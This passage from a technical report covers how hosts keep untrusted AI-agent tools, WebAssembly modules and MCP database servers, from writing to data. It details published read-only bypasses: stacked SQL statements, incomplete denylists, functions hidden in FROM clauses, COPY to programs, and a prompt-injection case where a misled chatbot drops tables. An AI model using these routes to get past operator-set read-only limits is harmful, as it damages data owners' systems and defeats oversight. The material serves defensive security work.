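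4. The runtime captures a backtrace, which lists the guest functions that were active. It then jumps to a handler that it set up when the host first called the guest, and so abandons all of those functions at once.
5. The host code that called the guest receives the stored error as its result.

After the host refuses the write call, none of the tool's code runs, including its cleanup code. Many languages close a file or end a transaction automatically when a function finishes, but here the function never finishes. So the host can't rely on the tool to return a connection in a usable state.

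A developer who wants a trap has to return an ordinary error from the host function. If the function panics, which is Rust's response to an unexpected failure, Wasmtime in a normal build catches the panic, carries it past the guest and raises it again in the host. If the host doesn't catch it there, a forbidden call from one tool can crash a host thread or the whole program. A WebAssembly exception is also unsuitable, because a module with a matching handler can catch it and continue running. Exceptions cannot cross a component's boundary, however, and Wasmtime converts them into traps.

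The host can also define its own error type for refusals that records the function and the handle. According to Wasmtime's *Enum Trap*, the root cause of an error is a trap code if the guest itself trapped, and otherwise the error the host function created. The host can therefore distinguish a refused write from a tool that divided by zero or ran out of fuel, Wasmtime's term for its allowance of instructions.

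By default the error also includes the backtrace, which shows how the tool got to the forbidden call. The backtrace doesn't contain the SQL text, so the host has to log that separately. The function names in the backtrace come from the module, so a hostile author can choose misleading ones.

### Can the host use the tool again?

Wasmtime lets a host call a plain module again after a trap, but not a component. It holds running instances in a container called a store. According to Wasmtime's *store.rs*, plain modules have to be able to continue after traps, so a store that has only ever held modules stays usable after one. If the store has held a component, a trap sets a flag, and Wasmtime then refuses to enter the components in it.

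In *Why does the trapped func call re...*, a test program by the user sammyne (2025) passed a component a name about a billion characters long to make it run out of memory. The first call trapped, and the next one failed with the message "cannot enter component instance". Another participant, bjorn3, explained that the component model requires blocking further calls to the instance so that nothing continues with corrupt state.

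Reusing a plain module is risky for the same reason, even though Wasmtime permits it. LLVM, the compiler framework behind Rust and many C compilers, may temporarily put garbage in memory, as long as it restores the correct value before the program can observe the change. According to bjorn3, LLVM also assumes that the memory won't be read after a trap, so it can skip restoring the value. If the host calls the module again, the module may read the garbage.

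The safest course in both cases is to discard the instance and make a new one. In Seyhun (2023), *How to recover from a trap*, Till Schneidereit says that every trap is fatal and leaves the store in an undefined state, which goes further than the current source code. He and another participant recommend instantiate_pre, which does the preparation once so that each new instance starts quickly.

A host should also give each tool a separate store. The flag belongs to the whole store, so if the sales-report and stock-correction components shared one, a forbidden call from the first would also disable the second. Wasmtime's developers made a similar change to their own test runner. *Put each component in its own store* (alexcrichton, 2025) explains that they expect the host to tear down the entire store after a component traps.

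### A trap is not a rollback

A trap stops the guest but doesn't undo what the guest has already done. Suppose the sales-report tool first uses db_query, which the gate allows, to send a statement that changes rows, and the database account behind handle 1 has permission to make the change. If the connection commits each statement as it succeeds, the change is already permanent when the tool later calls db_exec and traps. The log then shows one refused write, and an operator could easily conclude that the tool changed nothing.

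Let L(sᵢ) again be the lasting part of the state, now after the guest's i-th call, with s₀ as the state before the first. If the host refuses call n, then, ignoring other clients,

L(sₙ) = L(sₙ₋₁), but not necessarily L(sₙ) = L(s₀).

To get back to L(s₀), the host has to open a transaction before the first call and roll it back after the trap. A rollback doesn't undo everything, though. Values drawn from sequences, files written on the server and commands passed to another system all remain. A guest that can send its own SQL might also send a COMMIT, which ends the host's transaction and makes the changes permanent. The transaction is useful when a tool writes by mistake and fails halfway, but it doesn't stop a hostile tool.

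The trap also leaves the guest's memory unchanged. If the tool sets a variable to "correction done" just before it calls db_exec, the variable still has that value after the trap. If the host then reuses the instance, the tool's next answer might rely on a correction that never happened.

A trap does not clean up state on the host. The handle table keeps its entries, and the connections they refer to stay open. An open transaction keeps its locks, so it can block other clients even after the tool has stopped. If the host returns the connection to its pool with the transaction still open, the next tool's statements run inside that transaction.

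### Check, act, clean up

The host should finish every check before it sends anything to the database, then run the statement, and then clean up the connection whatever the outcome. If a developer instead lets the statement run and traps when db_exec returns a row count above zero, the change will already be permanent if the connection commits automatically.

The same mistake is possible with an optional Wasmtime feature that lets a host run its own code, called a hook, before and after each host function. If the first hook returns an error, the function doesn't run. If the second hook returns an error, Wasmtime discards the result and traps, but the function has already run. A permission check therefore belongs in the first hook, while the second is suitable for logging.

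The host code around the tool could look like this, assuming that the host opens one connection per question:

```
run(tool, question):
    conn = pool.take()
    conn.begin()
    outcome = tool.call(question)        # an answer, an error or a trap

    if outcome is an answer and tool may write:  conn.commit()
    else:                                        conn.rollback()

    if rollback/commit and conn.reset() succeeded:  pool.give_back(conn)
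    else:                                           conn.close()
    discard the instance and its handle table
    return outcome
```

The host rolls back a read-only tool's transaction even when the tool succeeds. This doesn't affect the results, because the host already has the rows, and it undoes many accidental changes. The host also resets the session to clear settings that a rollback may leave in place. If any of these steps fails, the host closes the connection, because opening a new one does much less harm than reusing one in an unknown state.

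A panic in the host would skip the cleanup at the end of this code, so the cleanup has to go in a construct that runs however the function ends, such as a "finally" block or a destructor in the host's language.

### Error or trap?

For a tool from an unknown supplier, a trap is usually better because it lets the host decide what the agent learns. An error code goes to the guest, which can hide it from the agent or misreport it. After a trap, the host writes the message and can state that this tool has no permission to change data. A vague message such as "the tool crashed" may prompt the agent to try again. Even after a clear message, the agent may attempt the change with another tool if it has one. In the PocketOS case, the agent responded to a credential mismatch by searching for a token elsewhere.

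A trap also slows probing. A guest that receives error codes can try thousands of combinations of functions and handles in a loop within one tool call. After a trap, the next attempt requires a new tool call, which the host can count, delay or block. Probing a correct gate gains the attacker almost nothing, since every forbidden call gets the same refusal, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts per second will find a mistake in the gate much sooner.

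The main disadvantage of a trap is that it makes a tool easier to disrupt. Suppose the sales-report tool runs nine queries and then tries to store the time of its last report. An error code lets it skip this optional step and return the nine results, but a trap stops it before it returns anything. An attacker who can get the tool to attempt a write, perhaps through text in a customer's order, can make it fail on every question.

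A guest that receives an error code can repeat the refused call indefinitely, which threatens availability. The host therefore needs a limit on calls or running time, which Wasmtime can enforce with fuel or an interrupt. Abandoning a slow call could make some versions of Wasmtime panic. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime is vulnerable to panic* describes the flaw, which occurred in asynchronous calls when a host dropped an unfinished call and later did so again with the same component instance. Versions 40.0.4 and 41.0.4 fix it, and hosts that never reused the store after dropping a call avoided it.

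For auditing, the host can log a refusal at the gate whether it traps or returns an error code. A trap automatically adds a backtrace and leaves one entry per run, whereas a guest that ignores error codes can fill the log with thousands of identical entries.

Error codes make more sense if the operator wrote the tool, trusts its error handling, and has given it something useful to do without the write. For example, if the host withdraws the stock-correction tool's write access, the tool can still list the differences between the shelves and the inventory and leave the changes to a person. The sales-report tool has no legitimate use for db_exec, so the host should leave out the import and also make the gate trap, in case a developer registers the function by accident.

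### Rejecting a whole action before it runs

Any of these run-time refusals may come after the tool has already done part of its work. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for one kind of agent by checking each complete action before any of it runs. The model writes the action in Scala, and the compiler checks it against the surrounding program. If the check fails, nothing runs, and the model gets the compiler's messages and can try again.

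In one example, a program has a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes a line that subtracts 50, then one that returns text. The second line has the wrong type, so the compiler rejects both and the balance stays at 100. An interpreter that checked types only as it ran the code would have subtracted the 50 before it found the error.

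A compiler can also enforce permissions. With capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, code can use a resource only if the surrounding program has given it a reference to that resource. If a program gave the model only a read function for the sales database, an action that read from the database and then called a write function would not compile, so the read would not run either.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the checker without a model, on roughly 400 pairs of host code and a generated snippet. Some snippets were correct and others had mistakes that agents commonly make. All the tests passed, which shows that the implementation behaves as its designers intended but is little evidence of how it handles attacks they didn't think of.

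LACUNA was then run on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions over a fixed collection of documents. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated actions before they ran. The agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question, and about two-thirds of the questions needed none. It answered 27.1% of the questions correctly.

The results on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, are less favourable. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with the same model. Zhao and colleagues describe this as on par with the benchmark's standard agent, but that agent solved 90.0% in their results. The standard agent makes ordinary tool calls, whereas LACUNA requires the model to write Scala, so the difficulty of writing Scala may partly explain the 14-point gap, in addition to the checking. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with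 LACUNA and 33.2% without it. On telecom tasks the compiler rejected 89% of its actions, and most turns made no progress.

Zhao and colleagues also tested prompt injection with tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini-high. These results are consistent with a limit they acknowledge, which is that the compiler can't stop a model from misusing what the task gives it, only from using what it doesn't have.

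The same limit applies to SQL. If a function takes arbitrary text, the compiler, like the gate, would let it receive a DELETE as well as a SELECT. The all-or-nothing property covers only rejected actions. An action that compiles can still fail halfway if the database refuses a statement, and its earlier effects remain. LACUNA also needs the source code, so it can't check a tool that arrives as a compiled WebAssembly module. The nearest equivalent for such a tool is the import check at instantiation, which also refuses the whole program in advance but examines far less.

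### Read-only calls on blockchains

Blockchain runtimes have enforced read-only calls on untrusted code for years. They run programs called contracts, which anyone can upload, and must answer queries about stored data without changing it.

Ethereum enforces read-only calls with an instruction called STATICCALL, which the proposal EIP-214 introduced in 2017. When one contract calls another with STATICCALL, the runtime sets a read-only flag for the call. If the called contract then tries to write to storage, create or destroy a contract, emit a log entry, or send money with a call, the runtime aborts it. The flag also applies to every further call that the contract makes, and no contract can clear it from inside. KeyKOS applied the same transitive restriction with its sense key.

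Unlike a Wasmtime trap, an abort in Ethereum includes a rollback. The runtime stops the call that attempted the write, undoes its changes, and returns an error code to the calling contract, which can continue. A database host can produce a similar result, with the gaps already described, by rolling back its transaction and sending the agent an error message.

However, a list of forbidden operations must be kept up to date. When Ethereum later added temporary storage, its designers had to specify that writing to it also fails under STATICCALL. Otherwise, read-only calls could have changed state.

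CosmWasm and NEAR are closer to the example host because their contracts are WebAssembly modules that reach storage through host functions. A CosmWasm contract has a separate entry point for queries. The runtime marks storage as read-only before calling this entry point, and the host functions that write or delete an entry check the mark and return an error that aborts the contract if it is set. CosmWasm's Rust library also gives query code a reference that only allows reading, so an honest developer who tries to write from a query usually gets a compile error. The check in the host still applies to contracts whose authors bypass the library.

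NEAR calls its read-only requests view calls. Its storage_write function checks whether the current call is a view call before it touches storage, and if so, it fails with an error naming the forbidden function. View calls also can't schedule calls to other contracts, so a contract can't pass the write on to another one.

These systems show that a host can give every guest a write function and still block it reliably during read-only calls. Their task is easier than a database host's because a contract writes to storage through a distinct instruction or host function, which lets the runtime recognise the write from the operation alone. A database host can recognise writes this way for db_exec, but not for db_query.

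## Can the host tell from the SQL text whether a statement writes?

The host can't reliably tell from the SQL text whether a statement writes. It can recognise most writes, and it can refuse any statement it doesn't fully understand. But a query can use a function or view whose code is stored in the database, and the text doesn't show what that code does.

In the example host, the check would go into db_query, after the gate has approved the handle:

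```
db_query(handle, sql):
    conn = gate(db_query, handle, READ)
    if classify(sql) is not "read":     refuse
    return conn.run(sql)
```

Developers have written `classify` in roughly four ways, ranging from checking the first word to checking every function in the statement. Most of the published failures come from MCP servers that run without a WebAssembly sandbox, but the check serves the same purpose there. Most of these failures are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

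### Looking at the first word

The read_query tool in ExecuteAutomation's MCP server for databases trimmed the spaces from the text, converted it to lower case, and accepted it if it began with "select". OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-59333, describes two kinds of input that this check misclassifies.

SQL text that begins with SELECT can still write in two ways. The first is stacked statements. The server passed the whole text to a PostgreSQL driver that runs several statements if semicolons separate them, so anything could follow a harmless SELECT. The second is a single SELECT that calls a function with side effects, such as a stored function that updates a table. The query can do this without using any word that looks like a write.

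Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it with a built-in PostgreSQL function that ends another client's session. He started a long query, looked up its process number through read_query, and ended it through the same tool. Ending a session disrupts other users but changes no lasting data, so it isn't a write in the sense used here. The advisory's severity score likewise includes no loss of integrity, which is hard to reconcile with its warnings about stored functions that update data and about an INSERT chained to a SELECT. The advisory lists every version up to 1.1.0 as affected and names no fixed version. It recommends refusing chained statements, limiting the tool to specific tables, and setting fine-grained permissions in the database.

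A first-word check also refuses harmless queries, such as those that start with a comment or with WITH, which analysts often use to name an intermediate result for the main query. A developer who gets complaints may add WITH to the accepted words. In PostgreSQL, this would let some writes through, because a WITH clause can contain a DELETE that passes the deleted rows to the SELECT after it.

Akamai, a security and content-delivery company, found the same check again when it examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool. The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only that a query began with SELECT. It also accepted network requests without authentication, and the combined flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, the company behind the server, added an authentication option, but Akamai reports that the weak SQL check is still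 in the code. Akamai writes that the flaw can allow a full takeover of the database, but it describes in detail only the ability to run any SELECT on any table.

### Searching for forbidden words

A denylist searches the whole text for words such as DELETE or DROP and rejects the statement if it finds one. This catches many stacked writes that a first-word check misses, but it lets through any kind of write the developer didn't think to list.

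ProxySQL, a proxy between applications and their MySQL or PostgreSQL databases, combined both methods in an MCP tool called run_sql_readonly. Sawicki reported a flaw in the tool and describes it in *CVE-2026-48774*. The tool converted the input to upper case, searched it for a fixed list of dangerous strings, and accepted it if it began with an allowed word such as SELECT. It then sent the original text to MySQL over a connection that allowed stacked statements. The list omitted several statements with side effects, including those that rename a table, change a setting or end another client's connection.

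Sawicki sent a SELECT followed by a statement that renamed a table. ProxySQL reported success and returned only the SELECT's result, but checking the database directly showed that the table had been renamed. The next query failed with an error because ProxySQL had returned the connection to its pool with the second statement's result still unread. An operator who saw only the tool's responses would have seen a successful read, then a seemingly unrelated connection error. Sawicki repeated the test on the official packages of versions 4.0.6, 4.0.7 and 4.0.8, and the rename succeeded on all three.

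The demonstrated attack depended on both mistakes. If the connection had refused stacked statements, the attacker would have had to send the renaming statement alone, and the first-word check would have stopped it. A host can switch off stacking without examining the SQL text. MySQL accepts stacked statements only if the client enables them, and PostgreSQL's protocol for prepared statements accepts one statement at a time. Sawicki recommends switching off stacking, replacing the string search with a parser, authorising each statement separately, and giving the tool a read-only database account.

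Sawicki gives 4.0.9 as the version that fixes the flaw, but the official record, MITRE's *ProxySQL MCP run_sql_readonly executes side-effecting MySQL multi-statements despite read-only contract* (2026), gives 3.0.9. According to Cannao's *Announcing ProxySQL 3.0.9 and 3.1.9* (2026), ProxySQL held back 4.0.9 because the 4.0 series, the one with the MCP tools, needed more testing. The next release in that series was 4.0.10, on 31 July. Cannao's *Announcing ProxySQL 3.0.10, 3.1.10, and 4.0.10* (2026) states that it comes from the same source code as 3.0.10, so it should contain the fix, although the announcement doesn't mention this flaw. Version 4.0.11 followed on 27 August and further hardened the MCP components (Cannao, *Announcing ProxySQL 3.0.11, 3.1.11, and 4.0.11*, 2026). Operators who use run_sql_readonly should therefore install 4.0.10 or 4.0.11 instead of 4.0.9.

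AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools from Amazon's cloud business, had a similar flaw in its PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes the flaw to an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, which let SQL modify data in read-only mode. The attacker doesn't need an account on the server and can instead place SQL in content that the server receives while a legitimate user is working with it, as with the misled agent in the prompt-injection examples.

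Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse result of weak checks in the same component. PostgreSQL's COPY statement normally moves rows in or out of a table, but one form passes them to a program specified in the statement, which runs on the database server. An attacker could use this to run operating-system commands on that server. The attack worked only where customers ran PostgreSQL themselves and had connected the tool with a superuser account or one with the specific right to run programs. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws, but AWS describes a database role with minimal privileges, not the upgraded list, as "the strongest control".

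Comments also make text searches unreliable. MySQL runs the contents of certain specially marked comments as code, so a check that removes all comments first searches a different statement from the one MySQL runs. MySQL also treats two hyphens as the start of a comment only if whitespace follows them. The documentation of laravel-mcp-safe-sql, a package for PHP applications, says its validator copies MySQL's comment rules exactly because "every divergence is a bypass". AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports a flaw of this general kind in AWS Labs' MySQL server, where inline comments could get a forbidden statement past the read-only check. The bulletin gives no further detail about the mechanism, but it lists versions up to 1.0.21 as affected and 1.0.23 as fixed, and calls the read-only mode a best-effort safeguard.

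A denylist also refuses harmless queries. A plain search for UPDATE matches the column name updated_at. Searching only for whole words solves that case, but a query for customer notes that contain the word "delete" is still refused.

#### How common are these faults?

In July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published a series of posts on SQL MCP servers in which he had found ways around read-only mode. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, gives a second-hand account, which puts the number of vulnerable servers at 14 and sorts the faults into three classes:

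- Incomplete denylists. Some servers blocked the obvious write keywords but not SET, which can change a database user's password.
- Insufficient validation. Some accepted several statements in one string, or a WITH clause that concealed another statement.
- Unprepared statements. Some built SQL by joining a tool's arguments into the text, so an argument could contain SQL of its own.

In at least one case, combining these faults on PostgreSQL let Hildebrand run code on the database server. Vivek names only two of the 14, MariaDB's official server and Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, and doesn't explain how Hildebrand chose or tested them. Without the total number of servers tested, readers can't calculate a failure rate. Vivek also sells a hosted alternative and gets at least one date wrong, dating a finding about the Anthropic server to April 2026 when it appeared in Datadog Security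 Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) in August 2025. Still, the first two classes closely match the flaws at ProxySQL, ExecuteAutomation and AWS, so Vivek's overall account is believable.

Researchers still propose lists of forbidden statements. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a JPMorganChase system that turns English questions into SQL. Its guardrail blocks nine kinds of statement: INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE, CREATE, ALTER, DROP, TRUNCATE and REPLACE. The paper doesn't specify whether the guardrail searches for these words or uses a parser, though the system does use a parser to check syntax.

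Either version would miss some writes. The list omits COPY and CALL (which runs a stored procedure), and it can't catch a SELECT that calls a function with side effects. A word search would also refuse harmless queries, since REPLACE is an ordinary text function in most databases. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a write from their SQL generator as unlikely, which is probably fair for mistakes by the model. They report how accurately the system answers questions but no test of the guardrail, and they don't discuss attempts by a user or a tool to bypass it.

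### Parsing the statement

A parser uses the grammar of SQL to turn the text into a tree. For a query that adds up March sales of product A, the root of the tree is a SELECT, with branches for the sum, the table and the conditions. The letter A is a leaf marked as a string.

Parsing the SQL into a tree removes several of the earlier problems. The word "delete" in a customer's note is part of a string, so the check can ignore it. The host can refuse input that produces more than one tree, as stacked statements do. It can also refuse any tree whose root isn't a SELECT, which blocks statements the developer never thought to list, such as one that renames a table.

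The host has to examine the whole tree, because the root alone does not show every write. A DELETE inside a WITH clause sits under a root that is still a SELECT. PostgreSQL's SELECT INTO creates a new table, and a similar form in MySQL writes the result to a file on the server. EXPLAIN only shows how the database plans to run a statement, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs it. The host has to refuse all of these forms. laravel-mcp-safe-sql, for example, refuses EXPLAIN ANALYZE and output to files.

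The parser also has to read the text exactly as the database does, or the host can misjudge a statement, as it can with comments. A general-purpose parser that supports twenty kinds of SQL is likely to differ somewhere from each of them. SqlAugur, an MCP server for Microsoft's SQL Server, avoids most of these differences by using Microsoft's own parser. Its developers claim that this blocks tricks with comments, strings and character encodings. The approach is sound, but the host should update the parser to match the database's version, since new versions can add syntax.

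Functions remain a problem even with a perfect parser. AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* points out that keyword checks and statement-type checks both test whether the statement is a write, while the danger may be in a function it calls. For example, PostgreSQL has built-in functions that read files on the database server, and a query that calls one is an ordinary SELECT.

### Checking every function in the tree

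The strictest text check refuses any function that isn't on an approved list. The list might include functions that add, round and format values, and leave out everything else. The host then has to visit every part of the tree:

```
check(node):
    if node.type not in allowed_types:            refuse
    for each function f that node calls:
        if f not in allowed_functions:            refuse
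    for each child of node:                       check(child)
```

The check refuses unknown types and functions by default, so a gap in either list normally blocks a legitimate query rather than letting a write through. The operator learns of these gaps when users complain about blocked queries, whereas a gap in a denylist can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Postgres MCP Pro, a server that helps agents tune and query PostgreSQL, used this method in its restricted mode but didn't apply the list everywhere. Callahan (2026) reports in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* that the server checked functions only in the type of node the parser uses for ordinary calls. SQL also allows a function in the FROM clause, where a table name usually goes, and the parser uses a different type of node there. The server allowed that type without checking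 the function's name, so a query could call a forbidden function that reads server files by placing it in the FROM clause.

This flaw, CVE-2026-85620, let an agent read any file that the database process could read, including passwords and encryption keys. Callahan doesn't report any writes through it. But the same gap applied to every function the list was supposed to block, so the restricted mode relied on its other protection, a read-only transaction, to stop those functions from writing. The flaw affects all versions up to 0.3.0. George Chen reported it in June 2026, and on 5 September the fix was still awaiting review. The cause suggests that the fix has to apply the list wherever PostgreSQL's grammar permits a function.

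An approved list blocks harmless functions until the operator has reviewed them. If the company has its own function for working out the fiscal quarter, sales reports that use it fail until somebody reads its code and adds it to the list. Even if the check walks the whole parse tree, it finds only the functions named in the SQL text.

### Why the text is not enough

Suppose a database has a view called march_sales. A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. If the view's definition calls a function, reading the view runs that function, but the text that reaches the host contains only the name march_sales, so the parser finds no function to check.

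Operators and overloaded functions can mislead the host in the same way. PostgreSQL lets users define operators, so even a plus sign can run stored code. It also allows several functions with the same name, and chooses between them by argument types and the order in which the session searches schemas, so an approved name may run a function that the host's operator has never seen. The unsigned review *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* found only one server with what it considers the correct design, a parser. It adds that stored procedures that run with their owner's rights can still bypass that server's check.

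A read-only guest can't create such views and functions, so they have to exist already, perhaps because a developer wrote them years ago for another purpose. This is quite likely in an old business database.

No improvement to the parser can remove the problem, and a short argument shows why. Let W(q, s) be true if running statement q in database state s causes a write, and let C(q) be the host's decision, either "allow" or "refuse". An ideal check would meet two conditions:

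- Safety: if C(q) = allow, then W(q, s) is false for every state s.
- No needless refusals: whenever W(q, s) is false in the current state s, C(q) = allow.

No check that depends only on the SQL text can refuse every statement that writes and allow every statement that doesn't. For example, `SELECT f()` calls a stored function. If `f` only adds two numbers, the query doesn't write and should be allowed. If a developer then replaces `f` with a version that deletes a row, the same query writes and must be refused. Because the text hasn't changed, the check gives the same answer both times, so it either allows the deletion or needlessly refuses the addition.

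A host could look up the definition of f. This works for simple functions, but f may call other functions, or build a SQL statement from the contents of a table and run it. Someone may also change f between the check and the query. And many databases allow loops in stored code, so f might write only after a long calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible calculation, whether it ends (the halting problem). The proof doesn't strictly apply to real servers, because their memory is finite, but no host could check all the possibilities in practice.

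Most hosts don't need to classify every statement correctly, because they can refuse some that only read. A useful check can be nearly as safe as refusing everything if it accepts only a single SELECT that uses tables, functions and operators that whoever runs the host has reviewed. Safety then depends on that review, and on nobody changing the reviewed objects later. The database can classify statements more reliably because it resolves names to specific objects. SQLite, for example, can report whether a compiled statement writes directly, but this check examines the compiled statement rather than the SQL text.

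### What inspection is good for

Checking the SQL text is still useful for catching mistakes. If the agent writes a DELETE, the host can refuse it before it takes up a database connection. The host can also explain the refusal, for example with "this tool accepts one SELECT, and your text contains two statements". The agent can usually fix the query on the next attempt, whereas it might misread a database's permission error as a faulty password.

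Inspection also lets the host add a row limit to any query that lacks one, as Vivek recommends. This keeps a careless query from filling the agent's input with a million rows, but it doesn't limit the work the database does, because a query that adds up a billion rows returns only one. Limiting that work requires a time limit in the database. Vivek also recommends an alert when the host rejects stacked statements or forbidden keywords, since a sudden increase in rejections may mean that someone is testing the check.

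A text check can block some things that database permissions commonly leave open, such as functions that a role with only SELECT rights on tables may still be allowed to call. It makes sense to use both, but operators risk treating the check as a substitute for permissions. According to Callahan, Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode appealed because it seemed to make a separate read-only role unnecessary. The documentation for laravel-mcp-safe-sql describes its check more modestly as "defense in depth, not a sandbox".

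A host that makes such a check should send exactly the text it checked. Akamai found that the MCP server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, failed to do this. Its query tool accepted a database name along with the SQL, and the server put that name in front of the SQL without checking it. The validator looked only at the first part of the query, so an attacker could put whole statements in the database name. Apache fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-66335, at the end of December 2025.

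### Accepting no SQL at all

The host can avoid classifying SQL by offering only fixed queries such as monthly_sales, whose SELECT has placeholders for the product and the month. If the guest passes a product name that contains a DELETE statement, the database searches for a product with that name and finds none. Hildebrand's third class of fault arises when a developer concatenates the values into the query text, so that the database parses them as SQL.

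Placeholders work only for values, not for the names of tables, columns or databases. This probably explains why developers who otherwise use them correctly still insert such names directly into the SQL text. If a tool lets users choose the column to sort by, the host should check the choice against a fixed list and insert the matching name from the list. The same method would have protected the database name in the Doris server.

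Fixed queries are inflexible. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a compromise in which a server gives the agent seven general tools instead of a SQL tool. The agent can list entities, read or aggregate records, create, update or delete a record, and run a stored procedure. An entity is a table, view or procedure that the operator has exposed under a chosen name. To compare two products, the agent asks for aggregated records from an entity such as Sales, and the server generates the SQL. The operator decides which roles may read or change each entity and which fields they can see.

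The host can now recognise a write from the operation, much as it can with db_exec, because deleting and reading are different tools. But Microsoft switches all seven on by default. For a read-only tool, the operator has to change the configuration:

```
"dml-tools": {
    "describe-entities": true,
    "read-records":      true,
    "aggregate-records": true,
    "create-record":     false,
    "update-record":     false,
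    "delete-record":     false,
    "execute-entity":    false
}
```

The last line matters because a stored procedure can do anything its author wrote it to do. Microsoft also lets operators offer individual procedures as custom tools, and each of those needs its own review. Permissions need attention too, since the introductory example gives anonymous users every operation on the Customers entity. An optional feature builds the configuration from the database's contents at each start. This is convenient but gives the operator less control over what the agent can reach, so a fixed configuration file is better for a no-write guarantee.

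Microsoft's main argument for this design is that models can make subtle errors in complex SQL, which is the kind people tend to want help with. Results from Bogdanov and colleagues give this some support. Their system, which used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, correctly answered 78.1% of the questions in BIRD, a standard test of turning English into SQL, and the scoring accepted answers that included extra values beside the right one. Newer models may well do better.

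Microsoft says its server produces SQL deterministically, but this applies only to the step from the tool call to the SQL, where the same call always produces the same statement. The model still chooses the entity and the filters, and it can filter for April when the user meant March. Microsoft gives no figures on how often agents choose correctly.

Operators also lose some flexibility, since the agent can't combine tables in ways nobody has prepared. A developer can fill a gap by creating a view and adding it to the configuration, but then has to check which functions the view calls, because the server's read tool will run them as part of the query.

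## What will the database engine itself refuse?

A database engine can refuse almost every lasting change, including many that the host can't recognise from the SQL text, but no single PostgreSQL setting blocks them all. A read-only transaction blocks writes even inside stored functions, but only until the guest manages to end the transaction. A SELECT-only role still applies after the transaction ends, but it may let the guest call functions that run with another user's rights. A host that needs a no-write guarantee should use both.

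If a function in the definition of the march_sales view deletes old rows, the engine checks the DELETE when a query on the view runs that function. In a read-only transaction, the query fails at that point. It also fails under a SELECT-only role, unless the function is set to run with its owner's rights.

### What a read-only transaction forbids

PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that fail in a read-only transaction. They are INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE and COPY FROM on any table that isn't temporary, every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command, and COMMENT, GRANT, REVOKE and TRUNCATE. EXPLAIN ANALYZE and EXECUTE fail if the command they would run is on the list. The PostgreSQL 18.2 edition has the same list, and both editions warn that read-only mode "does not prevent all writes to disk".

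Several things remain possible:

- The guest can change rows in a temporary table that already exists.
- It can draw numbers from a temporary sequence. Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, demonstrates that the same call on a permanent sequence fails, so the counter behind the company's order numbers is safe.
- It can change session settings with SET.
- It can use COPY TO, which isn't on the list. If the account has the necessary rights, COPY TO can write a file on the database server or pass rows to a program there, and either can leave a lasting change.
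- It can send a notification to other sessions. PostgreSQL delivers notifications only at commit, so a host that always rolls back also discards them.

PostgreSQL enforces read-only mode through checks in individual commands, so code that changes tables without going through those checks can still write. A commit message from July 2026, *Allow logical replication workers to ignore default_transaction_read_only*, gives an example. The function that sets a sequence's value calls the read-only check, so it failed in a replication process that ran under a read-only default. Other replication processes change tables directly, without calling the checked functions, and they kept writing. A database extension written in C could bypass the check in the same way, so the operator has to trust the installed extensions as well as PostgreSQL itself.

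### Who can switch read-only mode off

An administrator can use the setting default_transaction_read_only to make new transactions read-only by default for the whole server, one database or one role. But any session can change its own default with an ordinary SET, or open an explicitly read-write transaction. The *default_transaction_read_only* page on postgresqlco.nf describes the setting as a way to prevent accidental changes to data, and not really a security setting.

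Once a PostgreSQL transaction has taken its snapshot (its fixed view of the data), it can switch from read-write to read-only but not back, as PostgreSQL developer Andrei Lepikhov explains in Arye's 2025 mailing-list thread, *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*. If the host runs a harmless query right after opening a read-only transaction, the guest can't make that transaction writable, although it may still be able to end it.

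PostgreSQL's developers never intended read-only mode as a security control. Eisentraut (2003) proposed it in *Read-only transactions* to follow the SQL standard. In another early discussion, *Why READ ONLY transactions?*, one developer declined to call it a security provision because SET TRANSACTION defeats it fairly easily. Another replied with a patch that would have locked a connection into read-only mode for everyone except superusers, the accounts that bypass permission checks. PostgreSQL still has no such built-in lock.

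### The Datadog case

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL relied on a read-only transaction, and its input could end that transaction. Datadog Security Labs published the details on 21 August 2025. The server had a query tool that accepted any SQL, and in simplified form it handled each call like this:

```
conn = pool.take()
conn.run("BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY")
rows = conn.run(sql)              # sql comes from the agent
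conn.run("ROLLBACK")
pool.give_back(conn)
```

Inside the server's read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refused a single command from the agent to drop a schema. But the server's database driver accepted several statements in one string, so the input could end the transaction and then write. PostgreSQL ran that write in its normal read-write mode. When the server sent its ROLLBACK, PostgreSQL only warned that no transaction was in progress.

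An attacker didn't need direct access to the server. In Datadog's example, a chatbot looks up answers in a database, and an end user asks it to run a supplied query unchanged, supposedly to prepare a migration. If the model complies, it passes the query to the tool, and the query deletes the tables.

The repair changes two lines. The server now sends the SQL as a prepared statement, which may contain only one statement. The guest can still end the transaction, but it can't add a write in the same call, and the next call opens a new read-only transaction. The server also closes the connection after every call instead of returning it to the pool. The first change relies on this because the patch gives every prepared statement the same name, so each session should run only one query.

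The repair took a long time to reach users:

| Date | Event |
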